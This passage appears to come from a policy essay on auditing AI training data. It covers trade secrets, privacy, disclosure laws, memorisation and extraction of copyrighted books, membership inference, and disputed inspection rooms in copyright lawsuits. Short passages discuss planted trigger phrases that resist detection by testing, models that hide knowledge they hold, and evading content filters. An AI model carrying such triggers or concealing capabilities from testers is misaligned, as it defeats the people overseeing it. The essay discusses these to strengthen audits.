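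xAI's own precautions suggest that access need not destroy secrecy. It gives employees access only to the datasets they need, and only for as long as a project lasts. It also points to court orders that protect AI training data in other lawsuits as proof that the data is valuable. But protective orders generally exist so that the other side can use confidential material without publishing it.

### Personal data and dangerous documents

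Developers acknowledge that their training data contains information about people. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* states that some of its data may include personal information, although the company takes steps to reduce the amount. Anthropic's privacy notice about model training also covers people who have never registered for its services. Anthropic says it trains its model Claude not to repeat personal data "incidentally captured in training data", but an auditor who opens the original document could still read someone's address.

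Conversations with chatbots are more sensitive than most web pages, and people who let a company train on their chats have not necessarily agreed to let an outside auditor read them. A developer could let auditors search the conversations with software but not open them, and let them read web documents with names and addresses masked. Masking software will miss some details. But government data centres already let approved researchers work with confidential records, so privacy is more a reason for careful controls than for refusing access.

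The security argument is that an audit would create information useful to attackers. A list of the 200 documents most useful for growing a pathogen would save an attacker a long search, even if every document were already on the public web. LAION faced this problem when it removed links to abuse images from its public dataset. Disclosing how a filter works is also risky, since someone who knows which words it catches can write pages that avoid them.

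An export review can keep document locations and filter rules inside the developer's system and release only totals. The auditor would still leave knowing some of those locations and rules, so the developer would need to vet a small number of people. That is a drawback, though the developer's own safety staff pose the same risk.

### Evidence for lawsuits

Legal exposure is harder to deal with. In December 2025 Mark Gray, copyright policy counsel at OpenAI, urged California lawmakers not to require developers to tell copyright holders whether their works are in a training dataset. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (2025), Gray said AI companies were collaborating more with copyright holders and mentioned OpenAI's contract with the Associated Press. An author with no such contract would still want the information, partly to decide whether to sue.

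A locked computer can't remove the legal risk of an audit, because the risk comes from accurate findings. In an American lawsuit each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and these might include an auditor's report, drafts and search logs. An audit may also tell a developer for the first time that its corpus contains a pirated collection of books, and US copyright law allows higher damages for wilful infringement. A cautious lawyer could therefore reasonably advise the company against an audit.

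Narrowing the audit reduces the developer's legal risk only slightly. An auditor looking only for pathogen research may still find a dangerous protocol in a journal article that the developer had no right to copy. A plaintiff could also quote a raw count, like the one from EleutherAI's "RSV" search, without explaining how unreliable it was.

The law could limit how plaintiffs use audit findings, but that would take evidence away from people with valid claims. The risk of liability explains why a developer would refuse an audit, but it does less to justify the refusal, because an accurate audit would only make it easier to prove violations the developer had already committed.

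### Public summaries

The European Union and California both require developers to describe their training data to the public. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form developers must complete. California's AB 2013 lists twelve topics for the description to cover and leaves the format to the developer.

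| | EU template | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Large public datasets, the main websites scraped, and general descriptions of private data | Sources or owners of the datasets |
| Size | One of three broad ranges for each type of data | Number of data points, which can be a range |
| Filtering | Measures to remove illegal content and respect copyright opt-outs | Whether and why the developer cleaned or processed the data |
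| Data about people | Whether the developer trained on its users' data, and from which services | Whether the datasets include personal information |
| Synthetic data | The models that generated it | Whether the developer used any |
| Penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None in the law itself, though the state could use its unfair competition law |

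The Commission accepted much of the trade-secret argument. Developers do not have to reveal the "exact mix and composition" of their sources, and the size ranges are so wide that text corpora of 11 trillion and 100 trillion tokens fall into the same one. Developers must name the websites in the top 10% by amount of content scraped, but need only describe private datasets in general terms unless their use is already public. The AI Office, which enforces the rule, can check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly but will not check whether particular works are in the data.

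Developers were slow to publish summaries of their training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five by 12 January 2026, more than five months after the duty to publish them began for new models. The AI Office gained the power to enforce that duty on 2 August, and five days later the AI Accountability Lab counted 39 summaries in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2025.

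The lab, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, mostly gave the summaries a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. These grades reflect the lab's own scoring system, but some gaps are plain. No developer had named the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but didn't give the version. The lab also found that none of the summaries mentioned the data sources disputed in current lawsuits, which may reflect legal caution.

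OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) is a good test of what a reader can learn about safety from such a summary. OpenAI reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images. It names one public dataset, Common Crawl, and gives only the types of websites it crawled, such as patent and research repositories.

OpenAI writes that it collected scientific material and filtered it for "quality and safety", but it doesn't explain what the safety filter removes, so a reader worried about dangerous biology can't tell whether it targets pathogen research. OpenAI also writes that its measures against illegal images "may include" comparing files with fingerprints of known material, but doesn't say whether it did so for this model or what it found. It gives no information about planted documents or leaked test questions. If it had named the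 version of Common Crawl, researchers could have searched that version for planted pages, though they still wouldn't know which pages passed OpenAI's filter.

OpenAI's summary does list GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the models that generated its synthetic data, so an auditor who suspects that GPT-6 Astra inherited a fault could start with those models. But even a perfectly completed form would leave most safety questions open, because the template requires information about illegal content but not about dangerous knowledge, planted documents or test questions.

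OpenAI's California disclosure is shorter still, covering all its systems in a few paragraphs without naming any dataset. OpenAI writes that it started collecting data in about 2018, but in its European summary it dates the crawled data from about March 2013, before the company existed. The earlier date may refer to pages that others collected, but OpenAI does not explain the difference. The law firm Goodwin (2026) thought many developers had been waiting for OpenAI and Anthropic to publish first and would probably base their own disclosures on those two companies' versions.

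### xAI's challenge to the California law

xAI posted what it calls a "high-level, limited disclosure" the day after it sued. It argues that the state would be taking its trade secrets without compensation, that the law forces it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and that terms such as "dataset" are too vague. Bernal thought the free-speech claim had a "distinct possibility" of succeeding, which was not enough to suspend the law. He treated the summaries as likely commercial speech, which American courts protect less strongly, and was unconvinced that no consumer could use them to compare models.

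xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported that the court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November, so the duty to publish remains in force. xAI now argues that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals. California replies that the law asks for high-level descriptions, and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal.

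The state's supporters emphasise how little the law demands. In a *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology and its allies compare a training summary to an "ingredient label" and note that developers keep their datasets. However, someone who doubts a summary cannot check it the way a laboratory checks a food label, because they have no sample of the data to test.

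The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, makes a more direct safety argument in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, which suggests that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, and that outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has done it. That is a good reason to examine the data but a weaker defence of AB 2013, which does not require developers to list what they removed. OpenAI says of its data processing that it uses "a variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy.

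### Testing the finished model

xAI told the court that consumers care more about how a model performs than about technical details of its training data. It publishes test results on matters such as political bias. The same argument applies to safety, because the public needs protection from what a model does, and tests measure that directly.

Cen and Alur provide the technical basis for this view, arguing that training data alone is "typically insufficient for a rigorous audit". Developers can train very different models on the same data by changing the model's design, the training method and many smaller settings. If two companies started with the same corpus and only one trained its model to refuse requests for help with weapons, an auditor who saw only the corpus could not tell which model was safer. Cen and Alur compare testing a model through its inputs and outputs to crash-testing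 a car, which shows how the car behaves regardless of how it was built.

Their argument succeeds against audits that examine only the data, but few people propose such audits. Cen and Alur themselves think examining training data can play a key role, for instance in checking how a company acquires and cleans it. They also describe a case where examining the development process from the inside might have helped. Around 2017, Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes, which amplified emotional posts. The company did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021.

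Tests can also miss what a model has learned but does not show. A model that refuses to explain how to culture a virus may lack the knowledge or may have learned to withhold it. The difference matters if someone later retrains the model to remove the refusals. Testers could uncover some of this hidden knowledge by retraining the model in the same way, but they would need access to the weights or a developer willing to do the retraining for them.

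A planted trigger phrase is even harder to find by testing the model. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases, and a tester trying a million a second would need about four years to get through them. Trying every four-word phrase would take roughly 200,000 years. An auditor searching the corpus would not know the phrase either, but could look for odd phrases that recur across otherwise unrelated documents.

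Leaked test questions also make test scores hard to trust. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports that researchers supporting California gave this as one reason nobody can properly assess a model without basic information about its data.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

An experiment could show how much access to the training data adds to an audit. Researchers could hide dangerous documents or triggers in the training data of some models, then give two teams of auditors the same time and ability to test all the models. One team could also run approved searches on the training data. If both teams found the same problems, the case for keeping the data closed would be much stronger. Testing would look like a poor substitute for searching the data if the team without searches missed problems that the other found.

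Developers could test the trade-secret argument in a similar way by giving engineers only the results an export reviewer had approved and asking them to reconstruct the training mixture. A close reconstruction would support xAI's fears about partial information. A real leak through a controlled audit would strongly support closure, as would a lawsuit that used a voluntary safety audit against the company that allowed it. Public summaries would look more adequate if an outsider used one to find a safety problem the developer had missed.

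Thiel's search of LAION-5B is evidence against relying on tests alone. Tests of an image generator could have shown that it produced abusive pictures, but not which links its training dataset contained, and LAION needed to know the links to remove them. There is no comparable finding from a leading developer's private corpus, but because outsiders cannot search one, the lack of a finding is weak evidence about what the data contains.

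## What changes when the text has been trained into a model

In a HathiTrust capsule, the books stayed on the center's machines and scholars took away facts about them. An AI developer trains a model on the text and then releases the result, either by publishing the weights or by selling access to them. If the weights hold only general patterns of language, they resemble a very large table of statistics, but if they also hold passages of the original, the developer has released some of the text too.

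### A trained model under the export test

The HathiTrust Research Center released a file only if a person could read it and, as far as the center knew, nobody could easily process it into a substantial portion of any book. Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024 for anyone to download, has 70 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 140 gigabytes, more than 2,000 times the largest export request the center's system could process. Printing the weights as ordinary digits would defeat the purpose of the rule, because a reviewer who looked through them could not tell whether they contained a novel.

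Whether a model fails the reconstruction rule depends on how much of a book's text it can reproduce. The policy let scholars export topic models, which are also products of machine learning, because lists of related words reveal almost none of a book's prose. A large language model, however, may be able to reproduce whole pages. Because the policy protects "any individual volume", a low average rate of reproduction across millions of books would not be enough, and a reviewer would have to test the model on particular books.

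### How much text a model memorises

A model memorises training text when it stores the text in its weights, often in a form that someone can recover nearly word for word. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorisation from extraction, which happens when the model produces the text. A model may have memorised passages that nobody can extract.

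The most detailed measurements come from Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They tested 14 publicly downloadable models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers have used for training. They picked half of the books at random, and the rest included bestsellers, obscure titles and books by authors who were suing Meta.

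They took a passage of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. This is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

Even a model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would reproduce the passage only about 0.5% of the time. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if the model's chance of reproducing it was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. They repeated the test every 10 characters through the book, about 27,000 times for *The Great Gatsby*.

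Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. Cooper and colleagues could extract only about 0.6% of randomly chosen Books3 passages from Llama 3.1 70B. But the same model had memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. The table shows how much of two books lies in passages that a model would reproduce at least 1% of the time. All three models were trained on Books3.

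| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

Copying a book this way would be laborious because the tester has to supply half of it. So Cooper and colleagues also gave Llama 3.1 70B just the first few words of *Harry Potter* and let it continue from its own output. With about 100 lines of ordinary code, they recovered a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book. They call this an extreme case, but a model fails the HathiTrust test if even one book can be recovered like this.

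They also checked that the models weren't just guessing well. The Llama models could reproduce only copyright notices and popular quotations from books published in 2025, after their training ended. Phi 4, which had not been trained on whole copyrighted books, did reproduce four short passages from a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates. These were widely copied quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, which Phi 4 had probably learned from other sources.

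The figures probably understate memorisation, because longer prompts can extract more text. Prompting Llama 3.1 70B with 50 tokens extracted about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, while 800 tokens extracted nearly 80%. Memorisation also varies between developers' models. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist*, compared with 4% for a DeepSeek model and 6% for a Qwen model of similar size. Developers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicate texts from a corpus.

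When a developer keeps the weights private, only the model's answers leave the developer's servers. This arrangement is closer to a capsule, with software filters replacing the export reviewer. The filters are imperfect. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) extracted copyrighted text from the commercial models of all four companies they tested. For the first Harry Potter book, the amount ranged from part of the first chapter to almost the whole text, though most of their experiments recovered no more than 10% of a book.

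According to OpenAI, ordinary users rarely see copied text. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarises an October court filing in which OpenAI says its expert found 24 word-for-word reproductions in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, or about one per 830,000. But few people ask ChatGPT to recite old news articles, so the rate is weak evidence of how many articles the model has memorised.

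Some claims overstate how much models memorise. Cooper criticises *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reported that models given some extra training could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Its main measure counted any match of five consecutive words, whereas researchers normally require about 37. For a typical book, it also pooled some 30,000 outputs, roughly 100 times as much text as the book, and the prompts were detailed summaries that could leak the original wording. Cooper accepts that the experiments produced some genuine passages of hundreds of words, but thinks the evidence does not support the 85–90% figure, which people preparing lawsuits had asked about citing.

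### What the courts have decided

In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled that training a language model on copyrighted books was fair use. Neither ruling depended on memorisation. Debevoise's *Anthropic and Meta Decisions on Fair Use* (2025) explains that the plaintiffs in *Bartz v. Anthropic* did not claim that Anthropic's model Claude had given users copies of their books. Judge Alsup called the training highly transformative but ruled that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library of more than seven million pirated books.

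In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria reached the same result on training, mainly because the authors offered no evidence that Meta's model harmed their sales. He thought authors with better evidence might win, since a model could flood the market with competing books. Both judges indicated that proof that the models copied text exactly could have changed their analysis. Such proof would have been little help to the lead plaintiff, Richard Kadrey, who wrote *Sandman Slim*. It might have helped Coates with at least one book, because Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised most of his *We Were Eight Years in Power*.

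Ross Intelligence, an AI company, used summaries of legal points from Westlaw, a legal research service, to train a rival search tool. On 29 September 2026 an appeals court, the Third Circuit, held that this was not fair use. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, emphasised that Ross hoped to compete directly with Westlaw for "a highly similar purpose". Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the court took care to say the case did not involve generative AI, though lawyers expect to test its reasoning in cases that do.

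The largest pending case is the lawsuit by the *New York Times* and other news publishers against OpenAI. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* describes training and using its models as "transformative, non-expressive analytical uses". Libraries used the same idea to defend text mining. An industry group supporting OpenAI told the court that developers copy works to analyse them, not "to be consumed or distributed", according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. According to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*, the publishers reply that the companies want to be free to copy entire articles. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told the court that the training was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers probably was not.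 The court had not ruled by 2 November.

Memorisation weakens OpenAI's argument for some works more than others. HathiTrust's search results contained none of a book's prose, so the label "non-expressive" fitted them easily. The label fits poorly when a model can reproduce a whole novel, and better when the model has kept almost nothing of the text. Cooper and colleagues add that when a company releases a model's weights, the model itself is the product, which makes it harder to compare with copies that a company uses only internally.

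Courts in Munich and London have reached opposite conclusions about model weights. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled in favour of GEMA, a German music collecting society, finding that OpenAI had infringed copyright in song lyrics. It treated both the lyrics memorised in the model and those ChatGPT produced as copies. Ahmed and colleagues noted in January that the ruling was under appeal. n-tv's *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026) reports that GEMA also won a case on 31 July 2026 against Suno, whose AI generates music. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court compared Suno's model to an MP3 file, which discards some of a recording but still contains the song.

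Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over the image generator Stable Diffusion. On 4 November 2025 the High Court accepted that an AI model could in principle be an infringing article but rejected Getty's claim that Stable Diffusion was one, as the law firm CMS explains. The judge found that the model's weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy", as quoted in Barry Sookman's *copyright infringement and ai insights from stability ai v getty* (2025). Getty has taken the question to the Court of Appeal, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

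The Munich and London courts disagree about the law, but they also considered different models. Because memorisation varies so much between models and works, a general rule that weights are always copies, or never are, would be wrong in many cases.

### The auditor's use is a separate question

Whether an audit is non-consumptive depends on what the auditor reads and takes away, not on any of these rulings. An auditor who leaves with a count of the documents about enhancing viruses has taken a fact, even if a court later finds that the developer infringed copyright in all of them. Winning a copyright case also doesn't show that a developer's corpus is safe.

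OpenAI argues that training a model on an article is a non-expressive use. If that is right, counting the articles on a subject must be one too, so the argument also supports the auditor.

An illegally acquired corpus could still complicate an audit. Software usually builds an index to search a large collection quickly, and doing so makes more copies. Alsup judged Anthropic's pirated library separately from the training it supported, so a court might also judge copies made for an audit separately from the audit itself. The developer could reduce this risk by scanning the files without keeping an index, but searches would be slower.

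### When the developer deletes the corpus

Anthropic settled the *Bartz* case for $1.5 billion, and *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the court approved the deal in July 2026. The settlement requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, a natural remedy for the authors because Alsup had objected to Anthropic keeping them. Destroying the files is less helpful to an auditor. Lawyers can ask to inspect the data under court supervision during a lawsuit, but nobody can search destroyed files, and any model trained on them keeps whatever it learned.

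Suppose a developer deletes a pirated collection that included several hundred virology textbooks. Two years later, an auditor wants to know how one of the developer's models learned a dangerous laboratory technique. A search of the remaining corpus finds nothing, so the auditor may wrongly conclude that the model worked out the technique by itself, which would require a much more capable model than learning it from a textbook.

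A developer could preserve some evidence before deleting the text. A list of titles and a fingerprint of each file take up little space, and the fingerprints would show whether the training data had included an exact copy of a given file. But a fingerprint wouldn't match a different edition of the same book, and it can't be used to find out what the book contains. Page-by-page word counts, like those in HathiTrust's Extracted Features, would let a later auditor search for the name of a pathogen. None of these records would let the auditor check whether a passage gave usable instructions.

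The developer could also run an agreed set of safety searches before the deletion and keep the results, but the searches would only cover questions someone has already thought of. An independent custodian could hold a sealed copy for future audits. Authors might reasonably object, since they went to court to have the pirated copies destroyed.

Courts could also order a developer to destroy the model. Cooper and colleagues compare this to an order to destroy bootleg DVDs. Destroying the model would remove both the memorised text and a useful source of evidence about the corpus. The order would work poorly if people had already downloaded the model. Users downloaded Llama 3.1 70B more than 105,000 times from one website in May 2025.

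### Testing the model for traces of its training data

If the corpus is gone, or the developer refuses to show it, an auditor can still examine the model. A long, distinctive passage that the model reproduces exactly is very strong evidence that it was trained on that text, but weaker evidence of where the text came from. According to PayAuthors, OpenAI said in its October filing that it had used a blocklist to keep the news publishers' websites out of its data. A model that reproduced a *Times* article would not disprove this, because many other sites copy news stories. An auditor with access to the corpus could settle the question by counting the documents from each publisher's web address.

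Most training text never becomes extractable, so researchers also use a more sensitive test called membership inference. It uses a model's response to a particular text to estimate whether that text was in the training data. The simplest version measures how high a probability the model assigns to the text, since models usually assign higher probabilities to text they have trained on. But they also assign high probabilities to any text that is easy to predict, such as a standard legal notice, so the tester has to compare the result with similar text that the model has definitely not seen.

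In *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (2025), Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss applied a version of this test to OpenAI's models, using 34 books from O'Reilly Media, a technical publisher that Tim O'Reilly founded. They showed each model a passage from a book alongside three paraphrases and asked which was the original. Then they compared each model's performance on books published before its training ended with its performance on later books, which it could not have seen.

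One study measured the chance that a randomly chosen earlier text would score higher than a randomly chosen later one, so guessing would give 0.5. For text behind a publisher's paywall, GPT-4o scored 0.82, which suggests that OpenAI had trained it on some of the publisher's books. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, scored about 0.5.

Technical books change over time, and a model might recognise the original wording more easily in a book about an older programming language simply because it knows more about the subject. Rosenblat and colleagues included GPT-4o mini partly to rule this out, since its training ended at the same time as GPT-4o's. But a smaller model also memorises less and may be worse at the quiz in general, so the comparison cannot fully rule it out. Even if GPT-4o had seen the text, the test could not show whether OpenAI had copied it from behind the paywall or found it on another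 website.

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan, Suri and colleagues tried several methods of detecting whether a text was in a model's training data. Most barely beat guessing on models trained on the Pile. The researchers attributed some earlier successes to tests detecting other differences between the training texts and the comparison texts, such as their dates.

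Errors matter even more when an auditor is looking for a few documents. Suppose a developer says it removed 1,000 dangerous biology papers from its corpus, but 50 of them remain. A test that detects 80% of the papers in the corpus, and wrongly flags 20% of those that aren't, would flag 40 of the 50 and 190 of the other 950. Only about one in six flagged papers would have been in the training data. If the developer had removed all 1,000, the test would still flag about 200. The auditor would need to know the false alarm rate very precisely to tell 230 from 200.

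Many of these methods also need the probability that the model gives each token, which developers of private models often withhold. Failing to find a text is only weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on it. *Sandman Slim* was in the training data of all three models in the table above, yet none could reproduce as much as 0.5% of it.

These tests are therefore much better at exposing a false denial than at confirming a true one, and they work best alongside a search of the corpus. An auditor could take a long passage that the model reproduces and search the corpus for it. If the search finds it, the auditor can see which source supplied it and how often it appears. If not, either the search has failed or the developer has not provided all of the training data.

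## Whether auditors can trust what a developer shows them

HathiTrust had no reason to hide a book from a scholar, because a finding that novels had become more hostile to doctors since 1950, for example, would not harm the library. Journal publishers have a little more at stake, because someone like Hartgerink may find errors in articles they have sold. An AI developer has much more at stake, because its corpus may contain pirated books, or dangerous material that it has told the public it removed.

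A rough calculation shows how strong the incentive to hide data could be. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle the *Bartz* case. Suppose another developer expects a similar bill if an auditor finds a pirated collection, and thinks outsiders would have a 10% chance of noticing if it hid the collection from the auditor. Disclosing the collection would then be cheaper on average only if being caught hiding it would cost more than $15 billion. If outsiders had a 50% chance of noticing, the figure would fall to $3 billion. Many companies would be honest anyway, and all of them have employees who might talk to the press, but an audit is meant for people who don't want to rely on a company's honesty or on leaks.

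Copyright lawsuits provide the best evidence of how inspections work when the custodian has something to lose. In several, authors and publishers have searched private training data under their right to demand evidence.

### The inspection room in *Bartz v. Anthropic*

In February 2025, Anthropic and the authors suing it agreed on rules for inspecting its training data and source code. Under the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order* (2025) submitted to Judge Alsup, Anthropic would put the data on a computer in a secure room, either at its San Francisco offices or at another site it chose. The computer would have no internet connection and would come with Python, some standard packages for analysing data and text, and a file listing what the training data contained.

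The authors' lawyers and experts could ask for more software if they supplied it five days ahead and paid for it. Anthropic would install the software unless it objected. Everyone who entered the room had to sign a confidentiality agreement, show photo identification and sign a log. They could not bring in phones, cameras or drives. They could type notes on a separate computer and, at the end of the day, copy them onto their own device while Anthropic supervised. The notes could record which files the data contained but not reproduce any of the text. Anthropic could watch from outside the room, but only to prevent copying, and its lawyers were not supposed to read the notes.

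The authors could take text away only to prepare court papers, such as an expert's report. They had to save "reasonable portions" in a folder called "Print Request", with the file name and line numbers for each. Anthropic then had five business days either to hand over the material or to object that the request was excessive or unjustified. If it objected, the two sides had to discuss it within three business days, and if they still disagreed, the authors could ask the judge to decide.

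These rules are close to those of a HathiTrust capsule, but they don't prohibit an expert from reading a document for its content. They also give the custodian less power over exports, since Anthropic had to persuade a judge, whereas the HathiTrust Research Center made the final decision itself.

The rules include no way to check that the computer holds all the data. Anthropic would set up the machine and write the list of contents, and the two sides would negotiate "in good faith" over what to include. An author who suspected a gap would have to look for evidence elsewhere, such as in internal emails or sworn testimony.

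### Which data the developer brings

The law firm Sterne Kessler traces these arrangements to the rules that software companies use when opponents inspect their source code. One of the first such arrangements for training data came from *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit by authors, in September 2024, and other cases have borrowed from it. Training data is slow to search because it is far larger than source code. The plaintiffs in *Tremblay* cancelled a search for a single book in one of OpenAI's datasets because it would have taken more than six hours. At that speed, searching for 200 books one after another would take at least 50 days.

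A developer can also reduce what an inspector sees by proposing a limit that sounds reasonable. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) reports that OpenAI offered the authors suing it in *Tremblay* only the documents of at least 20,000 words in a GPT-4 training dataset. That would have covered most complete novels but not separate chapters or long excerpts. The judge ordered OpenAI to provide the whole dataset. The same limit would ruin a search for dangerous biology, because very few journal articles are that long.

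In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge refused to make Meta hand over its raw data because it was "massive compared to the datasets actually used", as quoted by Sterne Kessler. This is sensible in a copyright case, where the plaintiffs mostly need to know what the model was trained on. But an auditor testing a filter needs the raw data too, and would have to secure access to it before the inspection started.

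### OpenAI's sandbox

The dispute between OpenAI and the news publishers shows how badly an inspection can go. In February 2024 the *New York Times* asked OpenAI for documents showing how it had used *Times* articles in training. OpenAI offered to let the publishers search the data themselves. OpenAI's lawyers said at a hearing that September that the company did "not currently have tools" to search the datasets efficiently, and that the work would take either side a very long time. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to create a "sandbox", a tightly controlled environment in a single room in San Francisco.

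The publishers say in the *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs' Motion for Sanctions* (2026) that nearly a dozen disruptions interrupted the first week of their inspection, and that OpenAI refused to install some of their software and shut down searches that were still running. OpenAI told the court in November 2024 that the publishers' consultants had overloaded the file system with badly formed searches, and that the disruptions stopped once the consultants managed the machine properly. OpenAI also said it had installed hundreds of tools for them. By then the publishers had found millions of their articles but did not know how many more there were. Rijo puts the number of works now at issue at 10.8 million, which is too many to search for one at a time.

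Later that month the publishers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased all of the publishers' programs and search results on one of the machines. OpenAI says the *Times* had asked for a change to the machine's setup, and that this change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive, which the *Times* should not have been using to store its searches. OpenAI maintains that the change destroyed no actual data and that the *Times* only had to run the searches again.

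Both sides agree that a change to a machine OpenAI managed disrupted the publishers' saved work. They disagree about who caused the disruption and how much it mattered. The burden of rerunning a search depends on whether it takes minutes or days. Neither side claims that any of the training data disappeared. An audit could cheaply avoid this kind of argument by copying the auditor's results every night to a second drive in the same room that the developer could not alter. A log of every change to the machine would also help.

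The publishers spent another three months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run. This arrangement was close to remote execution, but the publishers had no independent way to confirm that OpenAI had searched all the data.

### The sanctions motion

On 9 July 2026 the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI. They allege that OpenAI had been able to search its training data all along and had already searched it for their articles. They rely mainly on the testimony of Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee who testified on the company's behalf for a second time in April 2026. According to the publishers, it showed that OpenAI had built tools to find *Times* content in its training datasets for Project Giraffe, an internal effort to limit how much protected text its models reproduce. The public version of the motion blacks out most of the testimony, so outsiders can't judge how much Monaco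 admitted.

The publishers also accuse OpenAI of deleting billions of ChatGPT conversations that it had a duty to keep, some after Wang had ordered it to preserve them. A lawyer for the *Daily News* calls this "hiding and destroying evidence" (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). The publishers want the court to stop OpenAI from relying on a sample of 20 million conversations, apparently the one in which its expert found only 24 copied passages. They say OpenAI deleted or replaced about a tenth of the conversations they had selected. If so, the low count is even weaker evidence of how often ChatGPT copies articles.

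The publishers also make a smaller allegation. They had spent months trying to get a set of 78 million ChatGPT conversations, and they say OpenAI told them in May 2026 that the set had been on the inspection machine for more than a year. They believe OpenAI had either forgotten what it had provided or concealed it. An auditor with access to hundreds of terabytes needs an accurate catalogue and someone responsible for maintaining it.

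OpenAI replied in August. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026) quotes its accusation that the publishers were attempting an "end run around proving their case". OpenAI said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars producing evidence. Mealey's' *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) adds that OpenAI considered its conduct routine for a heavily contested case and accused the publishers of mischaracterising events. At an earlier hearing, its lawyers had said that the Giraffe analysis answered "a different question" from the one the publishers asked, though a closely related one.

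That defence could be correct, because a tool for finding passages that a model is likely to repeat might not be able to list every *Times* article in a huge collection. But even a tool that found only some of them could have saved the publishers time, and they say they didn't learn what it could do until six weeks after the deadline for gathering evidence.

Wang has already criticised OpenAI's conduct at Monaco's first session, finding in an order quoted by the publishers that the pattern of objections had "impeded, delayed and frustrated the fair examination" of the company. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported in March that Wang had put off deciding an earlier request for sanctions. Wang postponed that decision again when ordering the second session, to see how Monaco performed, according to press coverage that Currier reproduces.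 Robin Feldman, a law professor, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026) that such a motion forces a judge to "get down in the mud". There seems to be no public ruling on the July motion as of early December 2026, so its main claims remain allegations.

The publishers say their request followed at least 14 motions and 11 hearings, and more than two years passed between their first demand and Monaco's second session. They could question OpenAI's staff under oath and ask a judge to punish false answers, which an auditor with an ordinary contract could not do. Even with those powers, the publishers needed two years to uncover a search tool if their allegations are true, and if they are false, two well-funded opponents supervised by a judge still could not agree on what the tool did. Either way, an auditor would be safer with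 checks that don't depend on the developer's description of its own systems.

Auditors have more difficulty trusting what a developer shows them when data has been deleted. OpenAI (2025) told the court that it had removed two collections, Books1 and Books2, in July 2022, a year before any author sued over its training on books, and had since recovered them. The authors suing OpenAI plan a separate motion about the destruction of book data. If OpenAI had published a fingerprint of each collection before it trained GPT-3, anyone inspecting the recovered files could now check whether they match the originals.

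### Fixing the dataset in advance

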